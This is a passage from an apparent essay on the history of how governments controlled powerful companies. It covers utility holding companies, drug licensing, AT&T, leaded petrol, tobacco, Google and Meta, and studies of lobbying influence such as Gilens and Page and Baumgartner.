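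In 1935 President Franklin Roosevelt backed a bill to break up pyramids of utility holding companies. Opponents called its central provision the "death sentence" because it would have abolished holding companies that could not show a need to exist. The industry urged its shareholders, employees and customers to write to Congress, in one of the largest lobbying campaigns the country had seen. The Senate kept the provision by a single vote, but the House rejected it 216 to 146 in early July.

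Some of the public's messages were fake. Denis Driscoll, a congressman from Pennsylvania, noticed that hundreds of the telegrams he received from the small town of Warren were signed with surnames from the start of the alphabet. Senator Hugo Black opened an investigation, in which a telegraph messenger testified that a utility's agent had paid him three cents for each signature he collected. Witnesses also testified that people had taken names from a directory and burned the original telegrams. Black's committee found that the campaign had cost the industry well over $1 million, and the companies could pass much of that on to customers.

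Congress passed a compromise, the Public Utility Holding Company Act, in August 1935. It required holding companies to register with the SEC, limited most of them to one connected regional system, and allowed at most two layers of holding companies above the local utilities. Most of the large groups refused to register and sued. The Supreme Court upheld registration in 1938 and the breakup provisions in 1946. Between 1938 and 1958 the number of registered holding companies fell from 216 to 18.

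The SEC mostly let the companies propose their own plans, and shareholders generally received shares in the businesses that the holding companies gave up. This made the process slow, but investors had less reason to fight it than if the government had seized their property. Critics later argued that the Act kept out new investors and stopped utilities from merging efficiently. Congress repealed it in 2005 after decades of lobbying. Seventy years after the Act passed, few voters remembered the holding-company pyramids it was meant to prevent.

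### Drug licensing

In the early 1930s, an American company could sell a new medicine without showing that it was safe. A 1906 law banned false labels, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to catch dangerous products after they were on the market. Reformers introduced a stronger bill in 1933. Patent medicine makers and newspapers that earned money from their advertising fought the bill, and it stalled for nearly five years.

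In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and the company had tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. FDA inspectors traced nearly all the remaining stock, but they could seize it only because the company had labelled it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. If the company had called the product a solution, selling it would have broken no federal law.

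Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938, about eight months after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths. Manufacturers now had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. They could go ahead if the FDA did not object within a set period, normally 60 days, so officials who had doubts still had to act before the deadline.

Companies did not yet have to show that their drugs worked. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the industry in 1959. His main target was high prices, but witnesses also described drugs that companies had promoted with little evidence of benefit. By the summer of 1962, the industry's allies in the Senate had weakened his bill, and it was in trouble. Then the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to let the sedative thalidomide onto the US market. Doctors abroad had prescribed it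 to pregnant women, and more than 10,000 babies were born with severe defects. Kelsey had kept asking the manufacturer for better safety data, and each request restarted the FDA's review period.

The Kefauver-Harris Amendments became law that October. They required "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug was effective, and barred the sale of new drugs until the FDA had approved them. They also applied to older medicines. The FDA reviewed more than 3,000 products licensed since 1938 and found about a thousand to be ineffective. But Congress dropped the proposal Kefauver had cared about most, which would have lowered prices by making companies license their patents to competitors.

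Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the market each year, and that patients lost more from the missing medicines than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Others replied that the number had already been falling, that it also fell in countries without the new law, and that many of the missing drugs would have added little benefit. The size of the harm is still disputed, but some patients probably waited longer for drugs that would have helped them. The industry has nonetheless operated under licensing before sale for more than eighty years, and other countries have adopted similar systems.

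### AT&T

By the mid-twentieth century, AT&T ran more than 80% of US telephones and carried nearly all long-distance calls. It also owned Western Electric, which made its equipment, and Bell Labs, the research laboratory where the transistor was invented. Regulators set many of AT&T's prices according to its costs. But because AT&T bought equipment from its own subsidiary, regulators had trouble telling whether those costs were reasonable, and other manufacturers had almost no one to sell to.

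The Justice Department sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from the rest of AT&T. The Defense Department relied on Western Electric for missile systems and for running a nuclear weapons laboratory, and it urged the Justice Department to leave AT&T whole. In 1953 the new attorney general met AT&T's general counsel privately at a resort and suggested that the company look for concessions it could accept. The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. AT&T kept Western Electric, but it had to stay out of most other industries and license its existing patents to US companies without charge.

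A congressional committee later condemned the settlement as a surrender, yet it had large benefits outside the telephone business. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and colleagues (2020) compared how often other companies' later patents cited the 7,820 patents that the decree made free with how often they cited similar patents that it did not cover. Citations to the Bell patents rose by roughly 15% in the first five years, and much of the increase came from small and young companies. The study found no effect within telecommunications. Rivals there could use AT&T's inventions for free, but the patents were worth little to them because they still could not sell to AT&T's network.

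That access became the main issue in the next two decades. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, let customers attach other companies' devices to the network from 1968, and in 1969 it allowed a small company, MCI, to offer private long-distance lines. MCI complained to the FCC, the courts and the Justice Department that AT&T was obstructing its connections to local networks. In 1974 the department sued AT&T again, this time to break up the whole system.

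AT&T had about a million employees and used its reach to lobby Congress. In 1976 nearly 200 members sponsored a bill, which AT&T had helped write, to protect it from long-distance competition. MCI, equipment makers and large business customers organised against the bill, and it failed. In 1981 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, urged the government to drop its antitrust case against AT&T because the military needed a single network. William Baxter, the head of the antitrust division, refused, and the judge ruled in September that the government's evidence so far showed violations of the law. AT&T settled in January 1982 and two years later gave up its local telephone businesses, which became seven regional companies.

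The breakup of AT&T took effect in 1984, 10 years after the second suit and 35 years after the first. Long-distance prices fell as competitors grew, but many households paid more for local service, which long-distance revenue had helped to subsidise. Watzinger and Schnitzer found in a 2022 study that US patenting in telecommunications rose by about a fifth after the breakup, mostly because of companies outside the old Bell System. The new structure did not last, and by the end of 2006 one of the seven regional companies had bought three of the others and AT&T, whose name it took.

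### What the successful attempts had in common

In both drug cases, a disaster led Congress to pass a bill that industry had been defeating, which fits Culpepper's view that business loses power when voters pay attention. But the disaster did not determine what the law said. Thalidomide raised a question about safety, yet the law that followed was mainly about whether drugs worked, because that was the bill Kefauver had ready. Reformers therefore gained a lot from drafting legislation in advance. A state can also act without a disaster, as it did when it broke up AT&T without a prior scandal on the scale of the elixir or the Insull collapse. Prosecutors and a judge handled that case, and they needed less public anger than a legislature would have. The long delays over tobacco show that public anger alone is not enough.

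Business rivals helped to solve the problem that Olson described, in which millions of people each lose too little to organise. Liverpool's merchants, the independent oil refiners and MCI were all small groups with a lot to gain. The East India Company had more MPs in 1813 than in 1793 but still lost the fight over the India trade in 1813, which is good evidence that such rivals matter. However, rivals want a rule that suits them, and the one that Manchester wanted harmed Indian weavers. Drug licensing shows that rivals aren't essential. No competing industry stood to profit from it, but the deaths of patients gave Congress a reason to act.

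A state also finds it easier to act when it can do without the company. The India trade is again the best test. In 1813 Parliament opened that trade, which no longer produced much revenue, but protected the China trade, which did. AT&T is a less clear case, because the Defense Department said it needed the company in the 1950s and again in 1981, but the government gave way only the first time. By 1981 MCI and other suppliers had shown that more than one company could provide parts of the service. The breakup also left the wires, exchanges and staff in place under new ownership.

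The other remedies also left operations intact. Standard Oil's refineries kept running after the company was broken up in 1911, power stations kept running after the utility holding companies were dismantled, and the Crown took over the East India Company's army along with its territory. A government can depend heavily on what a company produces and still replace the people who control it, but it has far less freedom to do so if only those people can keep the system working.

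Each of these governments also had a way to find out what the company was doing. Parliament's committees questioned Clive and his colleagues, the Bureau of Corporations examined Standard Oil's railroad rates, and Black could compel utilities to produce their records. In the AT&T case, the courts made the company hand over internal documents. The drug laws went furthest, because they made companies supply evidence about a drug before they could sell it. Under the other arrangements, officials had to know enough to start an investigation, and the company could keep earning money during it.

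## Cases in which control came late or only in part

US officials asked about the dangers of leaded petrol before it went on sale, yet drivers could buy it for more than seventy years. A federal regulator gained authority over cigarettes almost sixty years after the first strong evidence of harm. The harm from both products was slower and harder to trace than that from Elixir Sulfanilamide, which killed people within days and in a way that a doctor could link to a single bottle. Governments have acted sooner against the large digital platforms, but so far with modest results.

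### Leaded petrol

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead in petrol stopped engine knock, the uneven burning that wastes power and damages the engine. Alcohol also worked, but only in much larger amounts, and General Motors could patent the lead additive. The additive went on sale in Dayton, Ohio, in February 1923. The next year General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey, one of the companies left by the 1911 breakup, formed the Ethyl Corporation to sell it.

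Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In December 1922 the Surgeon General, head of the US Public Health Service, asked whether adding lead to gasoline would endanger the public. Thomas Midgley, the General Motors engineer who had developed the additive, replied that the company had thought seriously about this but had no experimental data. General Motors then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals, under a contract that eventually let Ethyl, the company that sold the additive, approve the findings before publication.

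In October 1924, five workers making a lead additive for gasoline at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died after hallucinations and convulsions, and more than thirty others fell ill. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded gasoline. The Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925, and Ethyl, the company that sold the additive, suspended sales. A committee of experts was given about seven months to study the question. It examined 252 drivers and garage workers and reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban, but warned that harm might appear after longer exposure and asked for more publicly funded research. Congress funded none, and sales resumed in 1926.

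For another forty years, the state did not learn what it needed to know about lead. Most American research on lead in that period came from the laboratory of Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist who was also Ethyl's medical adviser and took funding from Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont. Kehoe argued that the body naturally absorbs and excretes lead, and that lead was harmless below about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. US health officials now treat 3.5 as a reason for concern in a child. Some of his evidence came from Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic and still had lead in their bodies, but they ate from lead-glazed pottery. Kehoe said he would change his mind if critics produced data showing harm, but few of them could afford to collect any.

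Officials repeated what the industry told them. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered a rival petrol seller to stop telling customers that Ethyl's leaded petrol was unsafe. When Ethyl asked in 1959 to put more lead in each gallon, the Public Health Service regretted that nobody had done the research recommended in 1926, but agreed to the increase.

The geochemist Clair Patterson did the most to break this monopoly on knowledge. While measuring lead in rocks to work out the age of the Earth, he kept finding contamination in his samples. In 1965 he estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times as much lead as people naturally would.

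Congress gave the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to regulate fuel additives in 1970, more because of smog than lead poisoning. Car makers planned to meet new exhaust limits with catalytic converters, which lead ruins. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962 and now wanted unleaded petrol, so the lead industry lost its strongest ally. The EPA set limits on lead in petrol in 1973, and Ethyl sued. In 1976 an appeals court upheld the limits by five votes to four, ruling that the agency could act on a significant risk without waiting for proof of harm.

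Enforcement then worked well. Between 1976 and 1980 the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37%, closely following the amount of lead sold in petrol. This finding helped save the limits in 1982, when the Reagan administration considered loosening them. The EPA instead cut the permitted lead by about 90% from 1985 to 1986, after its economists calculated that stricter limits would bring benefits worth several times their cost. By the time the ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996, hardly anyone in the country still sold it.

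Other countries removed lead from petrol decades apart. Japan took it out of regular petrol in 1975, while Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021. In 2010 Innospec, a manufacturer of the lead additive, pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying it.

The harm in the meantime was very large, although nobody can measure it exactly. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had harmful levels of lead in their blood as young children, and that lead had lowered the population's IQ by a total of 824 million points, or an average of 2.6 per person. They combined blood surveys and petrol records with other studies of lead and IQ, and their estimate includes some lead from paint and pipes. The United Nations Environment Programme says that ending leaded petrol prevents more than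 1.2 million early deaths a year, but that figure relies on rougher extrapolation.

The owners of the leaded petrol companies mostly kept their profits. *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (Strine, 2025) lists leaded petrol with tobacco, asbestos and opioids. Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, argues that shareholders often make back all their money from companies that never pay for the damage they do.

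### Tobacco

In 1950 researchers in the United States and Britain found many more heavy smokers among lung cancer patients than among other patients. In 1953 an American team produced tumours in mice by painting cigarette tar on their skin. That December the heads of the main tobacco companies met in New York with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. Three weeks later they published an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to fund research and to put their customers' health above every other consideration.

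The federal government had learned the main facts by January 1964, when the Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The FTC quickly wrote a rule requiring health warnings on packets and in advertisements. In 1965 Congress replaced it with a milder law that required packets to say that smoking "may be hazardous". The law also barred the states from requiring anything stronger on the packet and, for four years, barred the FTC from requiring warnings in advertisements. Congress banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 1971, but it exempted tobacco from the main consumer safety laws of the 1970s. For decades, then, control failed mostly because Congress decided against stronger rules. Tobacco supported farmers, factories and tax revenue in several states whose members of Congress held senior positions.

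The tobacco industry also worked to keep the public from accepting what the government had learned. The Justice Department brought a civil racketeering case against the companies in 1999, and in August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that they had conspired for about fifty years to deceive the public. Her opinion describes the conspiracy in more than 1,600 pages.

The tobacco companies first set up a joint research body that looked independent. It paid for a good deal of respectable science, much of it on the basic biology of cancer and little on whether cigarettes caused it. Industry lawyers chose a separate set of "special projects" to produce evidence and friendly expert witnesses for lawsuits. The companies could then point to this work as a sign that the question was still open. A trade association kept saying that statistics cannot prove causation, and it asked for another study whenever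 a new one appeared. In 1972 one of its officials described the strategy in a memo as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

People inside the companies had much less doubt. Company scientists had listed cancer-causing chemicals in smoke by the early 1960s, and executives discussed nicotine as an addictive drug while denying in public that it was one. Kessler found that the companies avoided or shut down research that might incriminate them, moved some of it abroad, and passed documents through lawyers to keep them secret. They also sold "light" cigarettes to worried smokers, knowing people would inhale more deeply to get the same nicotine.

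Calling for more research was easier for the tobacco companies than winning the scientific argument. Smokers who found it hard to quit needed only a reason to wait, and so did senators who did not want to vote against tobacco. Scientists also routinely ask for better evidence, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the companies were sincere. Kessler could tell because she had the companies' private documents, most of which had become public only through lawsuits and leaks in the 1990s.

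For four decades, tobacco companies paid no damages to smokers. They argued in court that smoking had not been proved harmful, and also that smokers had always known it was. In 1994 Mississippi sued to recover what it had spent treating sick smokers. This approach was better because the companies couldn't blame the state for choosing to smoke. By November 1998 four states had settled separately, and the other 46 reached a joint settlement worth about $206 billion over 25 years. It restricted marketing, closed the industry's joint research body and opened millions of documents to the public.

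The settlement's payments to the states depended on cigarette sales, so the states had a reason to keep the companies in business. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict. The company warned that it might go bankrupt, and the attorneys general of more than thirty states asked the court to lower the bond.

Federal regulation came later still. The FDA claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled against it 5–4 in 2000, partly because Congress had already passed its own tobacco laws. The weak laws of the 1960s thus helped block a stronger rule a generation later. Congress finally gave the FDA authority in 2009, though not the power to ban cigarettes. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the bill, while its competitors complained that the advertising limits would protect its position. The corrective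 advertisements that Kessler had ordered in the racketeering judgment did not appear until November 2017 because of appeals and arguments over wording.

Partial control still saved many lives. Holford and colleagues estimated in 2014 that smoking had killed 17.7 million Americans since 1964, and that taxes, warnings, smoking bans and other measures had prevented 8 million early deaths. The share of American adults who smoke fell from 42% in 1965 to about 11% in 2023.

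### Digital platforms

Courts can make technology companies hand over internal documents, so governments have learned a lot about how the platforms work. Governments have had more trouble getting remedies that change much.

The Justice Department sued Google over search in October 2020. Google handled about 90% of US searches and paid Apple and others $26.3 billion in 2021 to make it the default search engine. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that these deals had illegally maintained a monopoly. The government asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he refused in September 2025, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. He banned exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some data with rivals, but he let Google keep paying for default placement.

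Both sides appealed. Federal enforcers want the appeals court to stop Google from sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. In October they were still arguing in the trial court about what the 2025 order required.

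A second federal judge, Leonie Brinkema, found that Google also had illegal monopolies in the tools that websites use to sell advertising. In September 2026 she too declined to order a breakup, and instead imposed a long list of conduct rules (Law360, *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*). In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) complains that two judges found that Google had broken the law and then let it keep its competitive weapons. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which backed the government in both cases. It is too early to say that the conduct rules will fail, but officials who know less about Google's systems than Google does will have to police them constantly. AT&T's regulators had the same difficulty before that company was broken up.

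The FTC let Meta, then called Facebook, buy Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, then sued in December 2020 to undo both purchases. It lost in November 2025, when Judge James Boasberg ruled that it had not shown that Meta still had a monopoly, because people now used TikTok and YouTube in much the same way as Facebook and Instagram. The FTC has asked an appeals court to revive the case. According to Meta's brief opposing the appeal, quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026), posts from friends make up less than 15% of Facebook's news feed and 5% of Instagram's. If those figures are right, the market that the FTC described has largely disappeared. The ruling leaves open whether competition solved the problem without the government or the government waited so long that it could no longer prove its case.

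The European Union tried to avoid such long trials with the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which came into force in November 2022. The European Commission designates the largest platforms as "gatekeepers", which must follow a fixed list of duties whether or not anyone has proved a monopoly. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million for favouring its own services in search results and for restricting how app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. According to *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (European Commission, 2026), Google had already begun testing changes to its search pages and had 60 days to comply or risk further penalties.

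The European Commission's €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act was about one day's revenue for Google's parent company. Security Affairs' *Google Fined €890M Under EU Digital Markets Act* puts the total of Google's EU competition penalties at €10.38 billion over nearly two decades. The Commission also acted under pressure from the US government, since President Trump had threatened to retaliate (McNeil, 2026, *EU strikes Google with $1 billion fine in major crackdown*). The Commission's orders to change Google's products may matter more than the fines. A week before the €890 million fine, it had told Google to give rival AI services equal access to features on Android phones.

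Lawsuits over harm to minors have moved faster. US platforms had long relied on Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects them from liability for what users post. The new suits target product design, such as endless feeds and notifications. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent towards a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. It awarded damages of $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against Google, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Asks California Judge to Throw out Landmark Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). The trial judge let the verdict stand, and both companies have appealed.

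A much larger case followed. Twenty-nine states had sued Meta in 2023, after *The Wall Street Journal* published leaked research from inside the company in 2021. The trial began on 18 August 2026 and ended eight days later in a settlement with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other large platforms adopt similar protections (Washington Examiner, *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*, 2026). Its 2025 revenue was $201 billion (Ortutay, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026), so the guaranteed payments average a little over two days of revenue a year.

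The settlement also requires Meta to accept an independent auditor who can take concerns to the states. Meta must limit users under 18 to two hours a day and block them from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the restriction. The daily limit falls to one hour if other platforms agree to similar terms, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The states evidently accepted that Meta would resist a strict limit that sent teenagers to its competitors.

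No appeals court has yet decided whether Section 230 covers these claims. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed the companies' appeal as premature (EPIC, *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses*, 2026). If the companies eventually win on Section 230, many of the remaining cases could collapse. Settlements postpone a decision, and Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube all settled the latest test case in the autumn on confidential terms. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) quotes a child safety campaigner who thinks Snap feared what its internal documents would reveal. The tobacco settlement, by contrast, put the industry's documents in public archives.

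### How long control took

For each case, the table gives a shorter and a longer lag in years. The shorter lag usually starts when the state was already acting or a scandal had broken. The longer lag starts from earlier evidence, ends at a later step, or both.

| Case | Shorter lag | Longer lag |
|---|---|---|
| East India Company | 12 (1772 reports of abuses to 1784 Board of Control) | 86 (1772 to end of company rule in 1858) |
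| Standard Oil | 5 (1906 federal report to 1911 breakup) | 31 (1880 dominance to 1911) |
| Electricity holding companies | 6 (1932 Insull collapse to 1938 ruling on registration) | 18 (1928 FTC inquiry to 1946 ruling on breakups) |
| Drug licensing | 1 (1937 deaths to 1938 Act) | 29 (1933 bill to 1962 approval requirement) |
| AT&T | 10 (1974 suit to 1984 breakup) | 35 (1949 suit to 1984) |
| Leaded petrol, US | 11 (1965 Patterson paper to 1976 ruling) | 72 (1924 deaths to 1996 ban) |
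| Tobacco, US | 7 (1964 report to 1971 broadcast ban) | 59 (1950 studies to 2009 FDA authority) |
| Google search, US | 5 (2020 suit to 2025 remedies) | 13 (2012 FTC staff report to 2025) |
| Google favouring its own services, EU | 2 (2024 DMA inquiry to 2026 fine) | 16 (2010 antitrust inquiry to 2026) |
| Meta and minors, US | 3 (2023 suit to 2026 settlement) | 5 (2021 leak to 2026) |
| Meta monopoly case, US | 6 so far (2020 suit, no remedy) | 14 so far (2012 Instagram purchase, no remedy) |

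For the ten cases with an end date, the median lag is five and a half years using the dates that give shorter lags, and thirty years using those that give longer ones. Someone could therefore choose defensible dates to argue either that democracies act quickly or that they hardly act at all.

The length of the delay depends on what counts as good evidence of harm. The deaths of 1924 proved that the concentrated additive could kill the people who made it, but did not prove that exhaust fumes harmed the public. The first limits that survived in court came 52 years after those deaths and 11 years after Patterson's paper. Counting from a lawsuit measures how fast a state moves once it has decided to act, which leaves out most of the time that people were exposed to the harm.

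Control came no faster in the five earlier successes than in the later group. With the dates that give shorter lags, the median lag was 6 years for the earlier successes and 5 for the later group. With the dates that give longer lags, the medians were 31 and 16 years. The later group's lags are shorter partly because the platforms are too young to have produced a lag of fifty years. The earlier successes also ended in more thorough control, such as a breakup or a licence, whereas several of the recent cases ended with a fine or a settlement.

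### The limits of case histories

These cases are not a fair sample of how states deal with companies, because historians remember them for being dramatic. Strine lists tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded petrol, which all turned out to be harmful. Any such list makes regulators look slow, because people rarely write books about regulators who stopped a dangerous product early.

Some failures are also missing from this record. Lead took a few IQ points from each of millions of children, a loss no parent or doctor could have noticed in one child. The harm might have stayed hidden for much longer if Patterson had not needed clean samples to date the Earth. Other products may have done similar harm that no one measured.

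Delay can also be reasonable. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded in 2023 that research had not shown that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population, although social media could harm some adolescents. A legislator who read that report may have hesitated because of the evidence rather than because of manufactured doubt. The products also had benefits. Leaded petrol allowed more powerful and efficient engines, and billions of people choose to use Google and Facebook.

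Early warnings look more reliable in hindsight than they were, because we remember the ones that came true. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin after it caused bladder cancer in rats. The diet food industry campaigned against the ban and Congress blocked it, much as it had protected cigarettes. Later research found that the cancers came from a mechanism specific to rats, and in 2000 the government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens. If saccharin had proved dangerous, it would probably appear in histories like this one as another example of an industry defeating its regulator.

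## Statistical studies of lobbying and political money

Case histories cannot show how often companies win ordinary political disputes, or whether they win because of money. Researchers have used opinion polls, lobbying reports and election results to study both questions. All these studies face the problem that companies choose where to spend. A company's money will look more powerful than it is if the company lobbies mainly for bills that would pass anyway, and useless if it lobbies hardest when it is about to lose.

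### Whose preferences become law

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014), the best-known study, led several news outlets to call the United States an oligarchy. It used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in federal policy. For each question, Gilens and Page estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile, counted the powerful interest groups on each side, and checked whether the change happened within four years. They then used a regression to estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed.

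The estimated chance that a policy would pass was 18% when 20% of affluent people supported it and 45% when 80% did. The chance was 16% when interest groups were strongly opposed and 47% when they were strongly in favour. Support among middle-income people made almost no difference.

The result for interest groups matters most for corporate power. The coefficient for business groups' estimated effect was 0.43, compared with 0.24 for mass-membership groups such as unions. Individual groups of each type had about the same influence, but roughly twice as many business groups took part in each dispute, as Olson would have predicted.

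Critics focused on the claim about ordinary citizens. Rich and middle-income people usually want the same things, which makes it hard to tell whom the government is following. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of both groups agreed on 89.6% of the policies. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 98 times and middle-income people 87 times, a difference that could easily be chance. But Congress and the president adopted 37% of the policy changes that only the rich favoured and 26% of those that only middle-income people favoured.

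Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, replied that getting what you want is different from having influence. A bus passenger who wants to go where the driver is already going will arrive, but does not control the route. Gilens also noted that the affluent were twice as likely as middle-income people to get the policies they strongly favoured. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, answered that this comparison used only 5.1% of the data, and that equal treatment would have changed about 20 outcomes in more than two decades.

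Bashir (2015) tested the regression method used by Gilens and Page on simulated data in which middle-income people had substantial influence, and reported that it wrongly put their influence near zero in more than a fifth of trials. Gilens showed that Bashir had discarded about 95% of his simulated datasets and that those he kept were unrepresentative. Without that filter and a second error, the method failed in fewer than 1% of trials. Bashir also made simpler points that still hold. The three factors together explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, and the data included at least nine questions about one trade agreement, NAFTA, each counted as a separate victory for the rich.

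A newer criticism is more damaging. Gilens's earlier work looked only at policies on which support among the rich and the poor differed by more than ten percentage points. Among these policies, support from the poor seemed to make no difference, with a coefficient of 0.02 against 0.46 for the rich. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) split the same 723 policies into those the rich liked more than the poor did and those they liked less. Within each set, a policy was more likely to pass when more poor people supported it. But the policies the rich liked more passed more often overall and tended to have less support from the poor, so the pattern disappeared when Gilens combined the two sets, an example of Simpson's paradox. After Enns added a variable for which group liked the policy more, the coefficients were almost equal, at 0.33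 for the poor and 0.31 for the rich.

This does not prove that the poor have equal influence. The opinions of the rich and the poor are so similar that the data cannot show whose preferences officials follow. Enns also simulated a world in which officials followed only the rich, and the corrected method still found that the poor had influence.

The statistician Andrew Gelman accepted the methodological point but doubted that it changed the political conclusion much. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated…”?*, Gelman (2026) noted that policies still passed more often when the affluent liked them more than others did. This pattern is odd because, among policies that the rich supported equally, those that the poor liked less were more likely to pass. If officials followed only the rich, the views of the poor would make no difference, and if they followed both groups, policies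 that the poor liked less would pass less often. Enns suggests that organised interests, the superrich or politicians' own views could explain the pattern. The polls cannot identify the superrich, because a household at the 90th percentile had an income of only about $146,000.

Enns then treated the public as a single group. On his scale, the coefficient was 3.11 for public opinion and 2.37 for business groups, a difference that was not statistically significant. So the evidence that business groups matter has held up better than the evidence that the public does not. The evidence on business groups is still correlational, and officials may sometimes have had their own reasons for wanting what business wanted.

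Results from other rich democracies are also less bleak than the original headlines. In *The Political Representation of Economic Interests*, Elkjær and Iversen (2020) used opinion data and a new dataset on which classes gain from taxes and public spending, and found that fiscal policy largely followed the interests of the middle class even as market incomes became more unequal. But this is weak evidence about regulation, where a company may care intensely about a rule that does not alter the distribution of income.

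All these studies depend on what pollsters ask about. Gilens and Page acknowledge that their data underrepresent tax breaks and subsidies aimed at one or two companies. Pollsters choose prominent issues, where Culpepper's theory of quiet politics predicts that business will be weakest.

### Whether the richer side wins

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues picked 98 issues at random from those lobbyists were working on, rather than from those pollsters asked about. They followed each issue for four years, beginning between 1999 and 2002. According to Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine, they interviewed more than 300 people and studied 20,000 lobbying reports.

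Baumgartner and his colleagues found that the side that spent more on lobbying won 52% of the time, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won 47% of the time. Resources of all kinds explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

The study is too small to rule out a moderate effect. The 52% figure comes from 64 issues, and if the side that spent more really won 60% of the time, a sample of that size would still show 52% or less about one time in ten.

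Money could also matter without the richer side winning more often, because opponents respond to each other's spending. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Each side then has a 50% chance whether both spend $10 million or both spend $1 million, so a researcher who looked only at evenly matched fights would find no link between the amount spent and success. Yet a side that halved its budget while its opponent spent the same would have only a 33% chance. Baumgartner's team found that well-funded campaigns tended to face well-funded opponents, with a correlation of about 0.4 between the two sides' resources.

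Alliances also make it harder to compare the success of rich and poor groups. When telephone companies tried to abolish a 3% federal tax on phone service, they paid for the whole campaign but recruited consumer groups to represent it publicly. Every group on a side gets the same result, so a poor group with rich allies counts as a winner whenever its side wins.

In the data, defenders of existing policy had the clearest advantage. After four years, policy had stayed the same on about 60% of the issues. A bill in Congress usually has to get through committees, two chambers and the president's office, and its opponents need to stop it only once. If a bill has a 70% chance of passing each of five stages, its overall chance is 17%. Supporters who make one stage certain raise that to 24%, while opponents who halve the chance at one stage lower it to 8%.

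The few issues on which one side had far more resources fit this pattern. Advocates of change had far more on twelve issues and got a change on five. Defenders of existing policy had far more on seven, and policy changed on one. Baumgartner and his colleagues add that existing policy already reflects lobbying in earlier decades, and a study of attempts to change policy will miss that influence. For a new industry such as AI, the existing policy may be no regulation at all, so companies that oppose new rules start with the advantage.

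That advantage depends on a country's institutions. In a 2015 study of 70 legislative proposals in the European Union, Andreas Dür, Patrick Bernhagen and David Marshall found that business groups were less successful than citizen groups. The European Commission and Parliament often wanted more regulation, and business was trying to stop them. The study covered only proposals the Commission had made, so it leaves out any that companies persuaded the Commission not to make.

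The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) tried to reconcile Baumgartner's findings with those of Gilens and Page. It suggested that a small top tier of established groups shapes policy, while the total spending on each side cancels out. But Baumgartner's team found that having more groups from *Fortune* magazine's lists of the most powerful lobbies did not reliably help a side, and Gilens and Page built their own measure from the same lists. A simpler explanation is that interest groups have a modest effect, which shows up in Gilens and Page's 1,779 cases but is hard to see in Baumgartner's 98.

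### Why companies do not spend more

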